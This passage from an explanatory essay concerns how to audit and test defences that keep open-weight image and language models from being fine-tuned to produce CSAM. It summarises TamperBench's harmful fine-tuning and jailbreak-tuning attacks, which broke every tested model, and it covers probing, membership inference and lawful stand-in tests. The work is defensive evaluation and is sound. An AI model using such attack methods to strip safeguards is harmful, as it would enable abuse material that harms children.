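Gaussian probing detects what someone trained a LoRA on. A positive result is strong evidence that the adapted model produces CSAM. A negative result is some evidence that it does not, but the model might still be able to produce CSAM if steered or fine-tuned further.

It comes closer to showing what a tool was made for, which Britain's new offence depends on. Mai and colleagues call recognising a specialised model an open technical problem.

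The method might still help to test a defence. An American hotline could fine-tune a protected model on CSAM and then probe its activations instead of generating images. But the classifier's labels show what a LoRA was trained on, not whether the training worked. A failed attack might change the activations enough to look like a successful one. Researchers would first have to use lawful concepts to show that probing can distinguish failed attacks from successful ones.

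### Detecting a class of training data that the auditor has never seen

An auditor might also want to know whether a developer trained a model on CSAM. Membership inference methods test whether a particular example was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, so the auditor compares the model's confidence with a threshold. Choosing the threshold is difficult because some pictures are easy for any model, even one that never trained on them.

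The usual solution is to train several similar models, called shadow models, without the picture in question and measure how confidently they classify it. This goes wrong when the auditor has no examples from the picture's class. A shadow model that has never seen a class gives its label almost no probability, so any confidence the audited model shows in that label looks like evidence that it was trained on the picture.

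In *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025), Thaker, Kale and colleagues measured the problem using image classifiers. They removed one of 20 classes from the auditor's data, then tested the auditor on that class. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the pictures outside the training data, a standard shadow-model method correctly flagged only 1.4% of those in it, barely better than guessing.

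Quantile regression did better. The auditor trains one small model to predict, for each picture, the confidence score that only 1% of similar pictures not used in training would exceed. On average this found 3.8% of the training pictures, and on some classes it found up to 11 times as many as the shadow models. On ImageNet it found about 3.8% of the pictures in classes for which the auditor had no data, whether 100 or 900 of the 1,000 classes were missing. An auditor with data from every class found 9.0%.

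These rates are too low to judge a single picture. If there is a 1% chance beforehand that the developer used a picture, a positive result raises it only to about 4%. A large collection is more informative. Among 1,000 pictures, the auditor would expect about 10 positive results if the developer had used none of them and 38 if it had used them all. For CSAM, a hotline or the police would have to supply the pictures.

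This calculation depends on the 1% error rate also holding for the unseen class. Thaker and colleagues prove a condition under which it does. Let P be the data that the auditor trained on, Q the data that the auditor wants to test, and φ(x) the features that the auditor's model computes for a picture x. The error rate carries over if

Q/P = ⟨φ(x), v⟩

for some fixed list of numbers v. In other words, the new data must be a reweighted version of the old, with weights that are a linear function of the features. This condition held least well on the dataset where quantile regression had its smallest advantage. But the researchers checked it using pictures from the missing classes, which an auditor doesn't have.

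Even a perfect audit would not establish resilience, because of concept fusion and because an attacker can supply the missing examples later.

### From a stand-in to the real harm

The remaining option is to test a defence on a lawful stand-in, as researchers did with children wearing glasses. If the stand-in is pictures of churches, the developer has to take a separate copy of the original model, protect it against churches by the same method used against CSAM, and then try to fine-tune that copy on the pictures. Fine-tuning the CSAM-protected model on churches would not show whether the defence resists attack, because a selective defence should allow harmless fine-tuning to succeed.

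For any selective defence, a stand-in test evaluates the method and not the released weights. Defences such as SpecDef obstruct all fine-tuning, so a developer can test them on the released model itself.

The inference from the stand-in to CSAM has five premises:

1. The copy protected against the stand-in resisted every attack that the developer tried, up to some budget.
2. Those attacks were as strong as any that an offender with the same budget would find.
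3. The method works as well against CSAM as against the stand-in.
4. CSAM is no easier for the model to learn than the stand-in.
5. A result that counts as a failed attack on the stand-in would also be useless to an offender.

If all five are true, the released model should resist fine-tuning on CSAM up to the same budget.

The developer can directly observe whether the copy resisted the attacks, but can less easily establish that the attacks were strong enough. A wide search and independent testers can make that more plausible.

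A method tested on a legal stand-in may work worse against CSAM simply because the developer had less material to build the defence from. For example, a developer who uses 50 photographs of churches to immunize a model against fine-tuning on churches can't lawfully repeat that procedure for CSAM. For a fair test, the developer should treat the stand-in as if it were illegal too, and build the defence from words, safe examples or substitute pictures alone. The test pictures should then go to a separate team.

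Whether CSAM is easier to learn is an empirical question that the developer cannot answer alone. A hotline might be able to help by measuring how quickly an unprotected model's loss falls during training on CSAM, which doesn't require generating anything. It could return a single number to compare with lawful concepts.

The last premise depends on how strictly the developer defines success. A drop in similarity is too weak a standard, so the stand-in test should count any recognisable picture as a success for the attacker.

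Testing on many stand-ins would make the argument stronger. Suppose a method resists attacks on 19 concepts. If CSAM were a 20th concept drawn at random from the same pool, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of being the easiest of the 20 to learn. But developers choose stand-ins because they are lawful and convenient, so CSAM is not a random draw, and the real risk could be much higher.

### What would make a stand-in fair

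A fair stand-in should be about as rare in the training data as the real harm. Van Gogh's style is a poor choice in this respect because image generators have usually seen many examples of it. In a filtered dataset, CSAM should be almost absent, while adult content and pictures of children may both be common. A closer match would be a combination of two concepts, where the developer has removed examples of the combination from the data but kept examples of each concept alone.

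The harmless substitute should also be about as difficult to draw as the harmful concept. Glasses are easier because they cover a small part of a face and look much the same on everyone. A concept that affects the whole scene, such as two people performing an unfamiliar dance, would test more of what an attacker has to teach the model. Researchers can measure difficulty by counting the examples and training steps an unprotected model needs to learn the concept.

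How different a concept is from what the model already knows matters separately from whether the concept is new to it. Sprigatito, for example, was new to the model but similar to other cartoon cats. One possible measure of this difference is the unprotected model's loss on pictures of the concept before any fine-tuning, compared with its loss on pictures of familiar subjects.

When an exact match is impossible, the stand-in should be easier to learn than CSAM, because a defence that blocks the easier concept gives some reason to expect it will block the harder one. But if the stand-in is too easy, every defence will fail and the test won't be useful for telling good methods from bad ones.

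None of these measures accounts for how determined an offender is. Creţu, who led the glasses study, told Koltermann that researchers need "better proxies that model adversarial intents". In a stand-in test, researchers could approximate that determination more closely by paying outside teams for every successful attack and letting them use any method within the stated budget.

### TamperBench and the search for the worst case

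TamperBench, the testing framework from Hossain and colleagues, shows how much the choice of attack matters. They attacked 21 open-weight language models, five of which had special defences, in nine ways:

- fine-tuning on harmful answers, with either full fine-tuning or LoRA
- harmful fine-tuning in another language
- three kinds of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines harmful fine-tuning with prompts for getting round safeguards
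- changes to the model's internal representation of a prompt, without changing its weights
- harmless fine-tuning, with either full fine-tuning or LoRA, to measure accidental damage

Every attack except the one on internal representations was run 40 times per model, with different settings each time. The reported result is the most harmful one among the trials that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. A program scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they met harmful requests.

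Every model reached a score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most effective kind of jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.84 across the models, compared with 0.82 for full harmful fine-tuning and 0.81 for harmful LoRA. Two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, were about as vulnerable as the smaller ones. Among the five defended models, TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its general knowledge score before any attack was only 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

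Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three base models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Booster, CRL and RSN-Tune, like SDD, left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's score on two of the base models.

#### Why a test with one setting overstates protection

Testing a defence against a single attack can overstate its resilience, because an attacker can try many attack settings and keep the best. Suppose 5% of the possible settings break a defence. A single random test has a 95% chance of missing them, but 40 random tests have an 87% chance of finding at least one. TamperBench's search does better than random testing because it uses earlier results to choose the next settings.

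The defender can also tune a defence to the test. Hossain and colleagues adjusted Booster's settings against a deliberately weak attack, and the score on one model fell from 0.56 to 0.07. That result alone would suggest an excellent defence, but against the full-strength attack, every defence they had tuned this way still scored at least 0.82. Li, Wang and colleagues found the same problem in image generators and warn that testing under conditions close to the defender's own simulation can give a false sense of security.

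The limit on lost general knowledge keeps testers from counting an attack as successful when it has badly damaged the model. When one model was tested without this limit, the version that looked most harmful had fallen from 59% to 18% on the general test, so its answers would probably have been of little practical use. Tests on image generators need a similar rule, because an attack hasn't succeeded if the generator can then make only ruined pictures.

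TamperBench is possible because researchers may lawfully fine-tune a language model on its harmful examples and read the answers. The trials on the 21 models alone included 6,720 attacks. An ordinary laboratory could not lawfully run even one such attack with CSAM, and an authorised body would struggle to run thousands. The worst-case search therefore has to use stand-ins. TamperBench's results can't serve as a stand-in for CSAM, because they concern refusals by language models.

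### What an honest claim would contain

A developer who can't test a model on CSAM can still make a useful claim, provided that it states what the tests covered. With invented numbers, it might read:

> We protected 12 copies of this model against 12 lawful concepts without using pictures of those concepts. Outside testers then attacked each copy with full fine-tuning, LoRA and merging. They tried 200 settings per concept and used up to 100 hours of computing per attack. Unprotected copies learned every concept within one hour. Eleven protected copies produced no recognisable picture in 10,000 attempts, and the protection on the twelfth failed after 30 hours. We protected the released model by the same method. Nobody has tested it on CSAM, and we do not know whether CSAM is easier to learn than these concepts.

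The results must include the time for the unprotected copies, because a protected model's resisting for 30 hours means little if an ordinary model takes 25. The failure matters more than the eleven successes, because an offender needs only one weakness. The developer should also report how much the defence reduced the model's ordinary performance and its capacity for harmless fine-tuning, and update the claim when someone finds a better attack.

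Evidence gathered after the release could eventually correct the claim. Kale and colleagues suggest tracing AI-generated CSAM found in circulation back to the models that produced it, to measure how well safeguards hold up. This would reflect what real offenders do, but tracing is difficult. Some generators add a hidden watermark to their images, and Mai and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether fine-tuning removes it. Even one confirmed case could show that a defence had failed, but because tracing is difficult, finding none would be weak evidence that it had worked.
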